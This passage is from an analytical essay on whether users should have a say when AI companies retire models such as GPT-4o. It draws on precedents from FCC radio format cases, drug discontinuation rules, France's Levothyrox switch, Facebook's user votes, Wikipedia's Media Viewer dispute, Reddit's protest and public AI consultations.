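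The judges also wanted a hearing on Zenith's claim that it had lost almost $2 million in six years. The listeners replied that Zenith used the station to advertise its own products and had not seriously tried to sell time to other advertisers. The FCC had rejected this argument because the listeners offered no facts to cast doubt on the losses, even though it kept the financial reports confidential. The court called that unfair and put the burden of proof on Zenith, which had the information. A similar rule would have helped GPT-4o's users, who believed that OpenAI had held down the model's usage and then cited the low figure as a reason to retire it.

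Over several cases, the court developed a test for when a change of music required a hearing. The FCC did not have to hold one if any of these was true:

- the change had caused no significant public protest;
- the station's fans were too few for the available frequencies;
- listeners had an adequate substitute in the area;
- the format could not pay its way even under efficient management.

GPT-4o's users would easily have met the first condition. Whether they met the others would have depended on how many people used the model, whether GPT-5.2 was an adequate substitute and how much the old model cost to run. OpenAI had evidence about each of these that users lacked.

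In the first of these cases, about an Atlanta station, the court had also explained why a majority should not always get its way. The new owner's survey found that 16 percent of the audience preferred classical music. Atlanta had about 20 radio stations, so it could serve the majority and still leave room for the 16 percent. If it had only one, it would make sense to play what most people wanted. AI companies can also run several models at once, but each extra model costs them money, whereas the Atlanta frequency already existed.

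### Why the Supreme Court left music to the market

The FCC disliked these rulings and in 1976 announced that it would no longer consider changes of entertainment format when renewing or transferring a licence. Listeners' groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit sided with them in 1979. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC, 7 to 2, in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981).

Both sides agreed that competition usually gave listeners enough variety, but they disagreed about what should happen when it did not. Justice White, for the majority, accepted the FCC's view that when a station abandoned its listeners, other stations often changed their music to attract them. Justice Marshall, dissenting, replied that the FCC itself conceded the market was imperfect. He added that a hearing was needed only when there was strong evidence that the market had failed. The lower court had reasoned that it might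 fail because stations earned their money from advertisers, and so had an incentive to play music for the people advertisers most wanted to reach.

That last argument is weaker for paying users of AI models, because their subscriptions give a company a direct reason to please them. But the FCC's point about rivals is also weaker for AI, because no rival can offer GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission, while any station can play Beethoven.

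The FCC also doubted that it could judge these disputes well. It would have to decide whether a format was unique, which might mean treating nineteenth- and twentieth-century classical music as different formats. It would then have to compare how many people liked the old and new formats, and how strongly. Even after a full hearing, the FCC said, it could not be sure that its choice would please listeners more than the station's would. Marshall pointed out that the FCC's own staff had sorted stations by format for a study, using the industry's categories. The lower court had suggested an even simpler method, treating a large and genuine protest as evidence that a station offered something people could not get elsewhere.

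With AI, it is easier to identify what users are losing, at least when a company retires a dated snapshot, but just as hard to compare their preferences. A regulator could not work out from usage figures how to weigh one person's grief for a companion against a slightly better answer for a thousand others. A hearing would be better suited to questions of fact, such as whether the new model can do a task the old one could.

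The FCC also worried that hearings would discourage experiments, since a station might not try an unusual format if dropping it later meant an expensive case. Marshall had evidence against this, because the same staff study found that stations had kept developing varied formats while the hearing rule was in force. An AI company might still release fewer experimental models if it expected a dispute over each retirement. It could reduce that risk by announcing an end date at launch, which a radio station trying to build an audience could hardly do.

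Marshall objected mainly that the FCC's rule had no exceptions. He accepted that the agency could normally leave music to the market, but wanted a "safety valve" that would let listeners show that their city was different. The majority replied that the law did not always require one. Marshall's objection was probably the dissent's best policy argument, since a narrow exception would have kept most of the benefits of competition and limited the number of hearings.

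The majority decided that Congress had left the FCC to choose whether to hold hearings, and that the FCC had given rational reasons for its choice. It did not decide that hearings were a bad idea. Listeners also had no constitutional right to have the government review the loss of their favourite programmes. Congress could have required hearings by passing a clearer law, though a broadcaster might have challenged it on free-speech grounds.

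Burger, by then Chief Justice, joined the majority 15 years after letting viewers into the WLBT case. The two positions are compatible, because WLBT's viewers said the station had broken rules it was bound to follow, while the radio listeners disagreed with a lawful choice about entertainment. AI users' complaints divide in a similar way. A developer who got three months' notice instead of the promised six can point to a standard OpenAI set for itself. A subscriber who finds GPT-5.2 cold has a complaint more like the radio listeners', and a regulator would find it much harder to judge.

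### What carries over to AI models

The older systems depended on legal powers that nobody has over the retirement of an AI model.

| | Electricity | Old telephone service | Radio | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people switch? | Usually not to another company's wires | Often, but some equipment may stop working | Yes, if another station plays similar music | Yes, but usually not to the same model |
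| What needs public approval? | Higher prices | Ending the service | Renewing or selling the licence | Nothing, for an ordinary retirement |
| What can the regulator refuse? | The increase | Permission to stop | The renewal or sale | Nothing, for an ordinary retirement |

Of the features of these earlier cases, dependence applies best to AI users. A business with software built around GPT-4.1 is in much the same position as the owner of an alarm panel that needs an old telephone line. Both can usually switch, but they have to find out what will break and pay to fix it. People attached to an AI companion may have no adequate replacement, which would make leaving harder for them than it was for most telephone customers.

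The argument from monopoly applies only partly to AI models. An electricity company's customers need protection because they have no other supplier, whereas ChatGPT's users can choose among several good chatbots. A company's monopoly on a particular model matters only when users really depend on that model.

Monopoly also helps pay for the hearings. A commission can let an electricity company recover the cost of a case, and of keeping old equipment running, from customers who can't easily leave. An AI company that raised its prices to cover similar costs could lose customers to a rival that didn't have to bear them. A rule that applied to all large providers would reduce this problem, though it would be harder to pass.

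The argument from a public licence hardly applies to AI companies. In the WLBT case, Burger stressed that a broadcaster receives free and exclusive use of a scarce public resource and accepts duties in return, whereas a newspaper's owners may run it as they please. AI companies buy or rent their chips and data centres, so in this respect they are closer to newspapers. But a hearing can have other grounds. Electricity customers won theirs because the rates affected them, and Congress could decide that some AI users are also affected seriously enough.

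The largest difference is still that no regulator has to approve a model's retirement. The FCC could tell Verizon to wait because Verizon needed its permission, whereas OpenAI could have retired GPT-4o on the planned date whatever the outcome of an official hearing.

Giving a government agency the power to refuse a change has its own danger. When the WEFM case first came before the D.C. Circuit, Chief Judge Bazelon warned that officials who reviewed changes in music might use the power to block something more controversial. Chatbot answers deal with politics far more directly than most music does. An agency that could stop a company from replacing a model could favour whichever model gave the answers the government preferred, even if users had asked for the hearing for other reasons.

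## What must a drug maker do before withdrawing or changing a medicine?

An American drug company only has to warn the government before it stops making a medicine, even one that keeps people alive, whereas a telephone company needs permission to end a service. Changing a medicine is often harder than withdrawing it, because a regulator normally has to approve a new formula before patients get it. In France, this system led to a dispute much like the one over GPT-4o, when a drug company replaced a thyroid medicine with a version meant to be better and thousands of patients said it made them ill.

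### Six months' notice in the United States

The duty to warn the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, comes from section 506C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, titled *Discontinuance or interruption in the production of life-saving drugs* in the U.S. Code, applies to prescription drugs that support or sustain life, or that prevent or treat a debilitating disease. Drugs for surgery and emergency care can also qualify. Under draft FDA guidance (2024), a disease is debilitating if it is associated with death or illness and substantially affects a person's daily life. The duty would cover insulin and thyroid hormone, but not a cough syrup sold without a prescription.

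A manufacturer must notify the FDA at least six months before it permanently stops making such a drug, or before an interruption in production that is likely to disrupt supply by more than a negligible amount. If six months is impossible, it must give notice as soon as practicable, and FDA regulations require that notice no later than five business days after production stops. OpenAI promises developers six months' notice for most of its API models, but no statute requires it to.

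The manufacturer has to give its reasons and, for an interruption, say how long it expects the problem to last. If the active ingredient is part of the problem, the manufacturer must name its supplier and any alternatives it knows of. The FDA also asks for a fuller explanation than "manufacturing delay" and for information that the law does not require, including the company's market share, its monthly sales and the date when existing stock will run out.

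A company must give notice even if other manufacturers sell an equivalent drug or its own market share is small. The FDA compares supply across the country, which a single company could not easily do. The duty applies separately to each strength and form of a drug, so a company that stops making one tablet strength must report that even if it keeps making the others.

The drug maker notifies the FDA, not patients directly. The agency must pass the information on to doctors' and patients' organisations as far as practicable, but it can't reveal trade secrets. Patients can also report a shortage through an online form.

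### What the FDA can do with the warning

The FDA can use the six months to look for another source. It can ask other manufacturers to make more, speed up inspections and reviews of their applications, or allow imports from a foreign factory. It can also extend the expiry dates of existing stock if the company has data to support this. But the FDA cannot make a company keep producing a drug or require anyone else to increase production, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Drug Shortages*.

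In 2025, 167 manufacturers notified the FDA of 1,424 potential shortages, according to *Drug Shortages CY 2025*, the agency's report to Congress. The FDA sped up 224 reviews and says it helped prevent 330 shortages. Four new shortages began that year, compared with 251 in 2011, the year before Congress extended the notice requirement to many more drugs. The FDA credits early notice for part of the improvement. That is plausible, but the agency is judging its own work and can't directly observe how many shortages would have happened otherwise.

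Patients whose drug is already scarce are worse off. CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on* reports that the average shortage had lasted 5.3 years in 2025, up from about two years in 2019. Discontinuations also rose, from 106 in 2024 to 170, and the most common cause was poor market conditions, especially low profit margins, which giving notice does not change.

The penalty for failing to give notice is weak, and Section 506C contains no fine. The FDA sends the company a letter, and the company has 30 days to explain why it didn't comply. Within 45 days of sending the letter, the FDA publishes it and the company's response on its website, unless the company had a reasonable excuse. The FDA has sent only 11 of these letters since 2014. That could mean that nearly everyone complies or that the agency rarely pursues those who don't, though the FDA says compliance has improved.

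American patients therefore get time and some information, but they have no right to a hearing and cannot stop the withdrawal. The time is useful mainly because another company can often make the same drug, whereas no other company could have made GPT-4o.

### Europe's new rules on finding another seller

EU law has required companies to tell national regulators at least two months before they stop selling a medicine, except in exceptional circumstances. In 2023, the European Commission proposed a reform of EU pharmaceutical law that would require 12 months' notice of a permanent withdrawal. Under the proposal, a company withdrawing a critical medicine would also have to offer its marketing authorisation (the legal permission to sell the medicine) to another company on reasonable terms.

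The European Parliament gave its final approval to the reform on 25 November 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) explains that the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, but most provisions will not apply until December 2028. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, companies will have to give notice before they withdraw an authorisation or stop or suspend sales in any part of the EU. For critical medicines and priority antimicrobials, they will also have to take steps towards selling the authorisation.

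EU governments will also be able to require companies to supply enough medicine to meet patients' needs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The FDA has no such power. European patients still do not get a veto or a formal part in the decision, but a regulator will be able to act for them instead of only receiving a warning.

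The duty to look for a buyer is the most interesting part for AI, because it can keep a product available after its maker stops selling it. An AI company might similarly have to offer to license a retired model to another provider. But the company would have a much stronger reason to refuse than a drug maker does. The other provider might learn a good deal from a recent model's weights about how the company builds its current models, whereas the buyer of a drug authorisation gets an old product whose patents have often expired.

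### Why France changed its thyroid tablets

People whose thyroid gland makes too little hormone usually take levothyroxine, a synthetic replacement, for the rest of their lives. About three million people in France took it in 2017, nearly all of them as Levothyrox, made by the German company Merck. Because small differences in dose matter, doctors adjust each patient's dose over several weeks using blood tests of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

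The old tablets lost some of their strength in storage. In 2012 France's medicines agency, now known as ANSM, asked Merck to keep the amount of hormone between 95 and 105 percent of the labelled dose until the tablets expired. Under the usual limits of 90 and 110 percent, two tablets labelled 100 micrograms could differ by up to 20 micrograms. The new limits reduced that to 10. Merck kept the same hormone but made the tablets more stable by replacing lactose, an inactive ingredient, with mannitol and adding citric acid.

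ANSM approved the new formula in 2016, and pharmacies began selling it at the end of March 2017. The agency and Merck had written beforehand to doctors and pharmacists, but not to patients, recommending extra blood tests for people at particular risk, such as pregnant women and people with heart disease. The box changed colour but carried no clear warning that the formula was new. The old version disappeared from pharmacies as the new one arrived, so patients could not compare the two or go back.

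Patients soon complained of exhaustion, headaches, insomnia, dizziness, muscle pain and hair loss. In June, one of them started a petition to bring back the old formula, and it eventually gathered more than 300,000 signatures. The health ministry opened a telephone line in August, and callers overwhelmed it. By the end of November, ANSM's regional centres had received more than 17,000 reports of side effects. By April 2018 the total was about 31,000, or roughly 1.4 percent of the people taking the new formula.

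In September 2017 the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, blamed the crisis mainly on poor information but announced that the old formula would return. It was back in pharmacies on 2 October as Euthyrox, the name Merck used for it in other countries. The government also brought in levothyroxine from other manufacturers, ending Merck's near-monopoly. Merck said the old formula's return was temporary but kept importing it for years.

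French patients waited six months to get the old tablets back, whereas subscribers got GPT-4o back within days. But the patients also got several alternatives, and could choose between the old and new tablets for much longer.

### How two equivalent tablets might still differ

Merck had compared the formulas before the switch. In the main trial, 204 healthy volunteers took one large dose of each version on separate occasions, and researchers measured how much hormone reached the blood. Average absorption from the new tablets was 99.3 percent of that from the old, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 95.6 to 103.2 percent. European rules for drugs of this kind required the whole interval to fall between 90 and 111 percent, so the new formula passed.

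Didier Concordet and colleagues reanalysed the trial volunteer by volunteer in *Levothyrox New and Old Formulations: Are they Switchable for Millions of Patients?* (2019). They found that more than half of the volunteers had absorbed an amount from the new tablet outside the 90 to 111 percent range. Some had absorbed noticeably more and others noticeably less, and these differences cancelled out in the average. The researchers concluded that the trial could not guarantee that an individual patient could switch safely without a new dose adjustment.

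A simple model shows why their finding did not settle the matter. Let *R* be the amount one volunteer absorbed from the new tablet divided by the amount from the old. Then:

ln *R* = *m* + *s* + *e*

Here *m* is the average difference between the formulas, *s* is how far this person's lasting response departs from that average, and *e* is chance variation between the two occasions, because a person absorbs slightly different amounts even from identical tablets. The official test of average bioequivalence assessed only *m*, but a patient who switches permanently cares about *m* + *s*. Concordet and colleagues measured *R*, which also includes *e*.

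Chance variation alone can put many people outside the range. Suppose absorption of the same tablet varies by about 15 percent from one occasion to another (an invented figure). The ratio of two measurements would then vary by about 21 percent (15 times the square root of 2), and about 62 percent of volunteers would fall outside the 90 to 111 percent range even if they took the same tablet both times.

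So the reanalysis did not show that half of all patients would react differently to the new tablets, but the original trial could not rule out large individual differences either. Each volunteer took each formula only once, so nobody can separate *s* from *e* for any one person. A trial of individual bioequivalence would have given each volunteer both versions at least twice. If someone absorbed more from the new tablet every time, that would be evidence of a real difference. European rules did not require such a trial, and Merck did not run one.

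### What the courts decided

Patients won in the French courts mainly because Merck had failed to tell them properly about the change. A court in Lyon rejected the claims of more than 4,000 patients in March 2019. The appeal court reversed this in June 2020 and awarded about 3,300 patients €1,000 each. France's highest civil court upheld that ruling in March 2022.

The award compensated patients for the distress this had caused them. It did not establish that the new formula was defective, and Merck could have sold the same tablets without this liability if it had put a clear notice on the box.

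In November 2017 a court in Toulouse ordered Merck to supply 25 patients with the old formula. Merck could do this because the old formula, sold as Euthyrox, was already in some pharmacies. In separate criminal proceedings, investigating judges placed Merck's French subsidiary under formal investigation for aggravated deception in October 2022, and ANSM for deception two months later. Both denied wrongdoing, and being under formal investigation in France is not a finding of guilt.

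### Were the patients mistaken?

The best evidence that the new formula was safe for most people comes from a study published in 2019 by ANSM and the national health insurance fund. They used insurance records to compare about a million people who switched to the new formula in 2017 with a similar group of about a million who had stayed on the old one in 2016. Deaths, hospital stays and long sick leave did not increase, but doctor visits did, mostly between August and October 2017, when the dispute was in the news.

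This is strong evidence against the most alarming claims, but much weaker evidence about what most patients reported, because insurance records do not show whether someone is tired or losing hair. A small group with a real problem could also go unnoticed in an average over a million people.

A patient can also feel ill after a change because they expect to, which doctors call a nocebo effect. The symptoms are real, but the new ingredient does not cause them. Something similar had happened in New Zealand after the manufacturer of its main thyroid tablet changed the inactive ingredients in 2007. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in the previous three decades to more than 1,400 in about 18 months. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) attributes much of the rise to media coverage and distrust, since tests found the new tablets equivalent to the old.

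Still, some French patients probably did need a different dose. If a doctor had adjusted a woman's dose while her tablets contained 92 percent of the labelled amount, new tablets containing the full 100 percent would give her almost 9 percent more hormone with no change to her prescription. ANSM had recommended extra blood tests for vulnerable patients because it knew that a switch could upset their hormone balance. But most of the TSH results included in the reports were normal, so wrong doses can explain only some of the complaints.

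The patients were probably wrong that the new tablets were generally dangerous, but they were right that they should have been told about the change. They may also have been right that a few of them needed a different dose after switching. Better information might have prevented much of the harm, whatever its cause. Patients who knew about the change could have asked for a blood test in May, and they would have had less reason to distrust Merck when a frightening news story appeared in August.

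Buzyn brought back the old formula while still defending the new one, so the science didn't have to be settled first. If there had been a hearing with patients' groups before the switch, probably nobody would have predicted hair loss, but somebody might well have asked why the box didn't mention the change.

### A small group that wanted animal insulin

People with diabetes had been injecting insulin from pigs and cattle for 60 years when drug companies introduced genetically engineered "human" insulin in 1982. It has the same chemical structure as the insulin people make, and companies could produce it without animal organs. Doctors switched most patients to it within a few years.

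Some patients said they no longer felt the warning signs, such as sweating and trembling, that their blood sugar was falling dangerously low. A person who misses these signs can lose consciousness. In Britain, patients and their families founded the Insulin Dependent Diabetes Trust in 1994, largely to keep animal insulin available for those who wanted it.

The evidence mostly went against them. A Cochrane review by Richter and Neises combined 45 trials with 2,156 participants and found no clear difference between human and animal insulin in blood sugar control or episodes of low blood sugar. But many of the trials were of poor quality, and they hardly measured quality of life or long-term complications. Most also tested ordinary patients rather than the minority who had complained.

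Colagiuri and colleagues tested that minority in a trial published in *The Lancet* in 1992. They recruited 50 people who said that human insulin had dulled their warning signs and gave each of them two month-long periods on human insulin and two on pork insulin, without telling them which was which. Patients missed the warnings about as often with either insulin and could not reliably tell which they were taking. A similar design, in which each person tried each version more than once, would have helped with Levothyrox.

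Fifty people are too few to rule out a rare sensitivity, and the campaigners did not accept that the question was settled. They kept some choice because a smaller company, Wockhardt, continued to sell animal insulin in Britain after Novo Nordisk, one of the largest insulin makers, withdrew its pork insulin there at the end of 2007. In the United States, manufacturers had stopped making beef insulin for people in 1998 and pork insulin in 2006. The FDA emphasised that this was the manufacturers' own decision, and it allowed patients to import animal insulin for their own use.

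The campaigners needed only one company willing to make animal insulin and regulators willing to let them buy it, so they did not have to convince everyone that it was better.

### What could carry over to AI models

Drug rules impose more duties when a medicine matters more. American notice requirements depend on how serious the disease is, and European regulators also consider whether patients have good alternatives when they decide which medicines are critical. A similar rule for AI could require little before a company changes a model's tone, and much more before it retires a model that a hospital's software depends on or that thousands of people rely on as a companion.

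Deciding which models are critical would be difficult. Each medicine has approved uses, so the FDA can tell from the label that a drug treats heart failure. GPT-4o had no such label, and people used it to write birthday poems, check computer code and find comfort while grieving. A regulator would have to classify uses instead of models, and would need the company's data or users' testimony to learn what those uses were.

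Letting the old and new versions overlap is simpler. France withdrew the old tablets before anyone knew how patients would respond to the new ones, and had to arrange imports after the protest. If both had been on sale from March 2017, patients with symptoms could have switched back at once, and ANSM could have seen how many improved. An overlap also reduces the harm if the company makes a mistake. AI companies already keep old models available alongside new ones for many developers, and could do so more consistently in consumer apps, though they would have to pay to run both.

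France also had regional centres, independent of Merck, where patients, doctors and pharmacists could report side effects and specialists could look for patterns. A user whose chatbot becomes worse at noticing suicidal messages after an update can usually complain only to the company that made the update. An independent reporting system could pick up such problems earlier. But publicity can multiply reports even when the product is sound, as happened in New Zealand, so the system would need to treat a sudden increase as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of harm.

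Even the FDA's weak penalty might have some use. Under a similar rule, a regulator could have publicly asked OpenAI, at very little cost, why it gave developers only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown.

The comparison calls for caution mainly because drug regulators have evidence about both versions before patients switch. Merck had to give ANSM trial results comparing the two formulas, and ANSM later released the data, which let Concordet and colleagues challenge the conclusion. No public body receives a comparable file when an AI company retires a model. The company may have tested both versions thoroughly, but users see only the results it chooses to publish, and those seldom cover what users say they have lost.

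For many ordinary tasks, this evidence would be easier to collect for AI than for drugs, because nobody has to draw blood or wait weeks for a hormone to leave the body. A company could take users who say the new model is worse and show them several unlabeled answers from each model in random order. If they consistently preferred the old model for a task such as translation, that would support their complaint. If they could not tell the two apart, the company would have some evidence for saying so. The test would work less well for AI companions, because a few blind comparisons cannot reproduce a relationship of many months.

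## What happened when online platforms let users vote or consulted them?

A blind test could show whether people prefer an old model for translation, but a company has to ask users to learn how many want to keep the model and what they would give up for it. Facebook held three user votes between 2009 and 2012 and promised to follow the result if enough people took part. Several AI companies have since consulted samples of the public, often about a thousand people. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators had no binding vote, but they interfered with how the sites ran.

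### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. It withdrew the change after 150,000 users joined a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC.

Facebook then gave users a formal role in later changes. *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the process. The company would publish a draft and invite comments, at first for 30 days. If it received more than 7,000 comments, users had a week to choose between the old documents and the new ones. The vote was binding if 30 percent of active users (anyone who had logged in during the previous 30 days) took part, and advisory otherwise.

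| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | About 60 million | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | Over 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old documents |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for the old documents |

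Facebook adopted the new documents after all three votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that the company waived the 30 percent threshold that year and called the result valid. Facebook lost nothing by doing so, because the voters had agreed with it. It also told users it would consider a lower threshold for future votes, according to the Associated Press (2009). But it kept the threshold at 30 percent, and in 2012 it used it twice to overrule people who had voted against the new documents.

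Facebook's December 2012 proposal included ending user voting. Schrage (2012) announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing documents, but that the new ones would take effect that day.

### Why 30 percent was out of reach

The final vote, which lasted a week, fell 317 million votes short of the threshold. To reach it, each person who voted would have had to bring along about 474 others. Engadget's *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012) pointed out that 300 million was more than twice the number of ballots cast in that year's American presidential election.

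Roughly as many people voted in December 2012 as in April 2009, but five times as many votes were needed because Facebook had grown. Even a threshold of 1 percent of users would have required 10.6 million votes in 2012, almost 16 times the actual turnout.

Switzerland holds frequent referendums, and an average of about 45 percent of voters take part in any one of them, according to research cited in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026). Over four years, 80 to 90 percent vote at least once. People who skip one vote may therefore still care about others, and low turnout on a privacy policy doesn't prove that Facebook's users were indifferent to all of the company's decisions. But Facebook required a turnout two-thirds as high as the Swiss average for a vote on terms and conditions.

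The threshold was also flawed because it gave supporters of Facebook's changes a reason not to vote. In December, 79,731 people voted for the changes, and each of those votes raised the turnout and so brought the opposition slightly closer to a binding victory. In effect, Facebook counted a billion users who didn't vote as consenting. Requiring 30 percent of users to approve any change would have been just as bad, because Facebook could never have changed its terms.

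Facebook was partly responsible for the low turnout. Engelmann and colleagues used software to group 5,269 comments from the time of the final vote by topic, and found many complaints that nobody had heard about the vote. Some users found the notice in their spam folders the day after voting closed. Facebook had shortened the comment period to one or two weeks for some proposals, and it published the last proposal the day before Thanksgiving. Schrage replied that the company had made "substantial efforts" to inform users through emails and news feeds.

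During the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users that showed people which of their friends had voted, and it raised turnout by an estimated 340,000 votes. Engelmann and colleagues fault the company for not doing the same for its own votes. They are right that Facebook could have tried harder, but a similar gain would not have been enough, because its users fell 317 million votes short of the required turnout.

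Users could force a vote much more easily than they could win one. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website to gather the 7,000 comments that forced the June 2012 vote, and many users pasted in identical text. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, complained that the comment threshold rewarded quantity over quality. The criticism was fair, but Facebook had written the rule itself and could have replaced the threshold while keeping the vote. Instead it dropped the vote, kept a seven-day comment period, and added webcasts and a page where users could put questions to its chief privacy officer.

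Sources disagree about whether the comments achieved much. Facebook said in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) that it had processed more than 150,000 of them since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on decisions. Both could be true, since in December 2012 the comments led Facebook to clarify how it would share information with its affiliates, but it still went ahead with the sharing. A comment period on retiring an AI model might easily lead to a similar result, such as a better export tool with no change to the retirement date.

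The 150,000 people who joined a protest group in 2009 got more from Facebook than the 589,141 who voted against it in 2012. The protesters had no formal procedure to use, but they embarrassed the company in public before it had settled on its position.

### Wikipedia's editors and Media Viewer

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the servers and much of the software behind Wikipedia, while volunteers write the articles. In 2014 the foundation introduced Media Viewer, which showed a large version of an image over the page when a reader clicked on it. Many editors disliked it, partly because it hid the page with the image's details.

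English Wikipedia's editors discussed whether Media Viewer, a tool for displaying images, should be on by default, and 64 people said no, five said yes and one was neutral. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to switch it off. *Echoes of the past haunt new conflict over tech initiative* (The ed17, 2014) reported that the Foundation's staff objected that 70 people were only 0.06 percent of the site's active editors. Turnout in Facebook's last vote was also 0.06 percent. The Foundation's lead software architect dismissed such discussions as "self-selected surveys of a tiny subset of our user base". Most people who read Wikipedia never edit it and had not taken part.

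This was a good objection, but it applied to the Foundation too. One editor replied that the leading candidate in the 2013 election to the Foundation's board had received only 787 votes. Another said that if the Foundation believed readers liked Media Viewer, it could run surveys and tests to prove it. The Foundation said in an August update that its feedback showed many readers found the tool useful, and that readers would struggle to find it again if it were off. Editors could turn it off in their settings.

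Wikipedia's editors included some volunteer administrators who could change the code that ran on every page, a power Facebook's users lacked. In 2013 one of them used it to make another unpopular feature optional, and the change remained in place. When an administrator tried this with Media Viewer on English Wikipedia, his edit was reversed within the day and he was threatened with suspension of his powers.

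The German dispute went further. Thoma's *MediaViewer and Superprotect* reports that 72.5 percent of voters in a poll that ended on 8 August 2014 wanted Media Viewer off by default. An administrator called DaB. had told the Foundation that German editors were asking only that people should have to switch Media Viewer on, not that it be removed completely. When the Foundation declined, he disabled it for everyone. On 10 August the Foundation created "superprotect", a lock that only its staff could open, and used it to stop him.

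The lock angered many more people than the image viewer had. Nearly 1,000 volunteers signed an open letter against it. German editors voted 664 to 103 to have it lifted, according to a reader's comment on Tony1's *Media Viewer* (2014). The Foundation unlocked the page within weeks, but its director insisted that the Foundation must have the final say on changes affecting all users. It did not remove the superprotect feature until November 2015, according to The Signpost's *Wikimedia Foundation finances; Superprotect is gone* (2015). According to one German editor, the editors had meanwhile removed DaB. as an administrator because he had gone beyond what they had voted for.

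The Foundation kept Media Viewer but planned a clearer link to the image's details and an easier way to turn the tool off. It also switched the tool off by default for logged-in users of Wikimedia Commons, its image library, because they mainly work on the images. That exception was probably the best outcome of the affair, because it gave a group with an unusual need a different default without deciding the matter for millions of readers.

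The editors did better when they objected earlier. In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of some mobile articles. Editors were overwhelmingly hostile, and the Foundation paused the trial. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes several of them. Pausing a small trial is much easier than withdrawing a finished product, and the Foundation also depended on these editors to write and maintain the articles.

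### Reddit's moderators go dark

Unpaid moderators run Reddit's forums, which are called subreddits. In April 2023 the company announced that it would charge for its API, which had been free. Several popular apps for reading Reddit could not afford the fees and closed. Moderators who relied on outside tools, and blind users who relied on outside apps, feared losing them as well.

Moderators could make a subreddit private, which hid it from most visitors. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) counted almost 7,000 subreddits that did so on 12 June, including some of the largest, such as r/funny and r/science. Reddit told Fortune (2023) that morning that it did not plan to change anything. It had already exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. It later threatened to replace moderators who kept their subreddits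 closed, and most reopened. The art forum reopened but for a while accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

Reddit could withstand the protest because it was losing little money. The apps it was driving out showed no Reddit advertisements, so Reddit lost no advertising revenue when their users left and gained some when they moved to the official app. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) concludes that the changes were probably good for Reddit's finances. Lemmy, a rival site, grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 in a month and then fell to around 32,000, while Reddit had 73 million daily users.

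In 2024, Reddit then began requiring moderators to get staff approval before making a public subreddit private, which had been their main means of protest. According to Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible*, the rule is widely seen as an attempt to prevent another shutdown. In September 2026, Reddit announced that it would close its public API altogether in November.

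Wikimedia and Reddit each responded to a protest by taking away the power that had made it possible. Wikimedia restored that power after 15 months, but Reddit has not. The difference may reflect how hard each organisation's volunteers would be to replace. ChatGPT's users have no comparable power because they do not run any part of the service. When the GPT-4o campaigners cancelled their subscriptions, the chatbot kept working as usual for everyone else.

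### Asking a sample instead of everyone

The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* quotes a user who complained after Facebook's last vote that more than 650,000 responses must be plenty, since about 3,000 would be enough to measure opinion to within 3.5 percentage points. When opinion is evenly split, the usual margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, so 3,000 responses would be accurate to within about 1.8 points. But that formula applies only to people picked at random. Facebook's voters chose whether to take part, and having more of them does not correct for that.

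During the Media Viewer dispute, an editor proposed that the Wikimedia Foundation survey about 400 randomly chosen editors four times a year, with a margin of error of about five points, and survey readers the same way. The editor guessed that this would cost $100,000 a year.

Technology companies have since tried something similar, mostly to decide how products should behave. In December 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, held a forum on bullying in virtual reality with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries took part. They answered a survey, read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, asked experts questions and then answered the survey again. The method is meant to show what people would think if they had time to consider a subject, which an ordinary poll cannot do.

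In 2023 Meta consulted about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots. They discussed how human a chatbot should seem and whether it should draw on past conversations, and were fairly comfortable with both as long as users knew what was happening. Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it had not promised to follow them. In 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle and PayPal in backing a Stanford forum on AI agents, so that several companies could share one consultation.

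Anthropic's experiment, also in 2023, had a more direct effect on a model. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a written constitution, which overlapped by about half with its own, and trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

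Anthropic did not put that model on sale, but in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. When it published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it described feedback from outside experts and Claude models rather than from a new public sample. In December 2025, however, it had Claude interview about 81,000 of its users about their hopes and fears about AI. Those users volunteered, so they are not a representative sample, but the interviews make it hard to argue that a company lacks the resources to ask people what they use a model for before retiring it.

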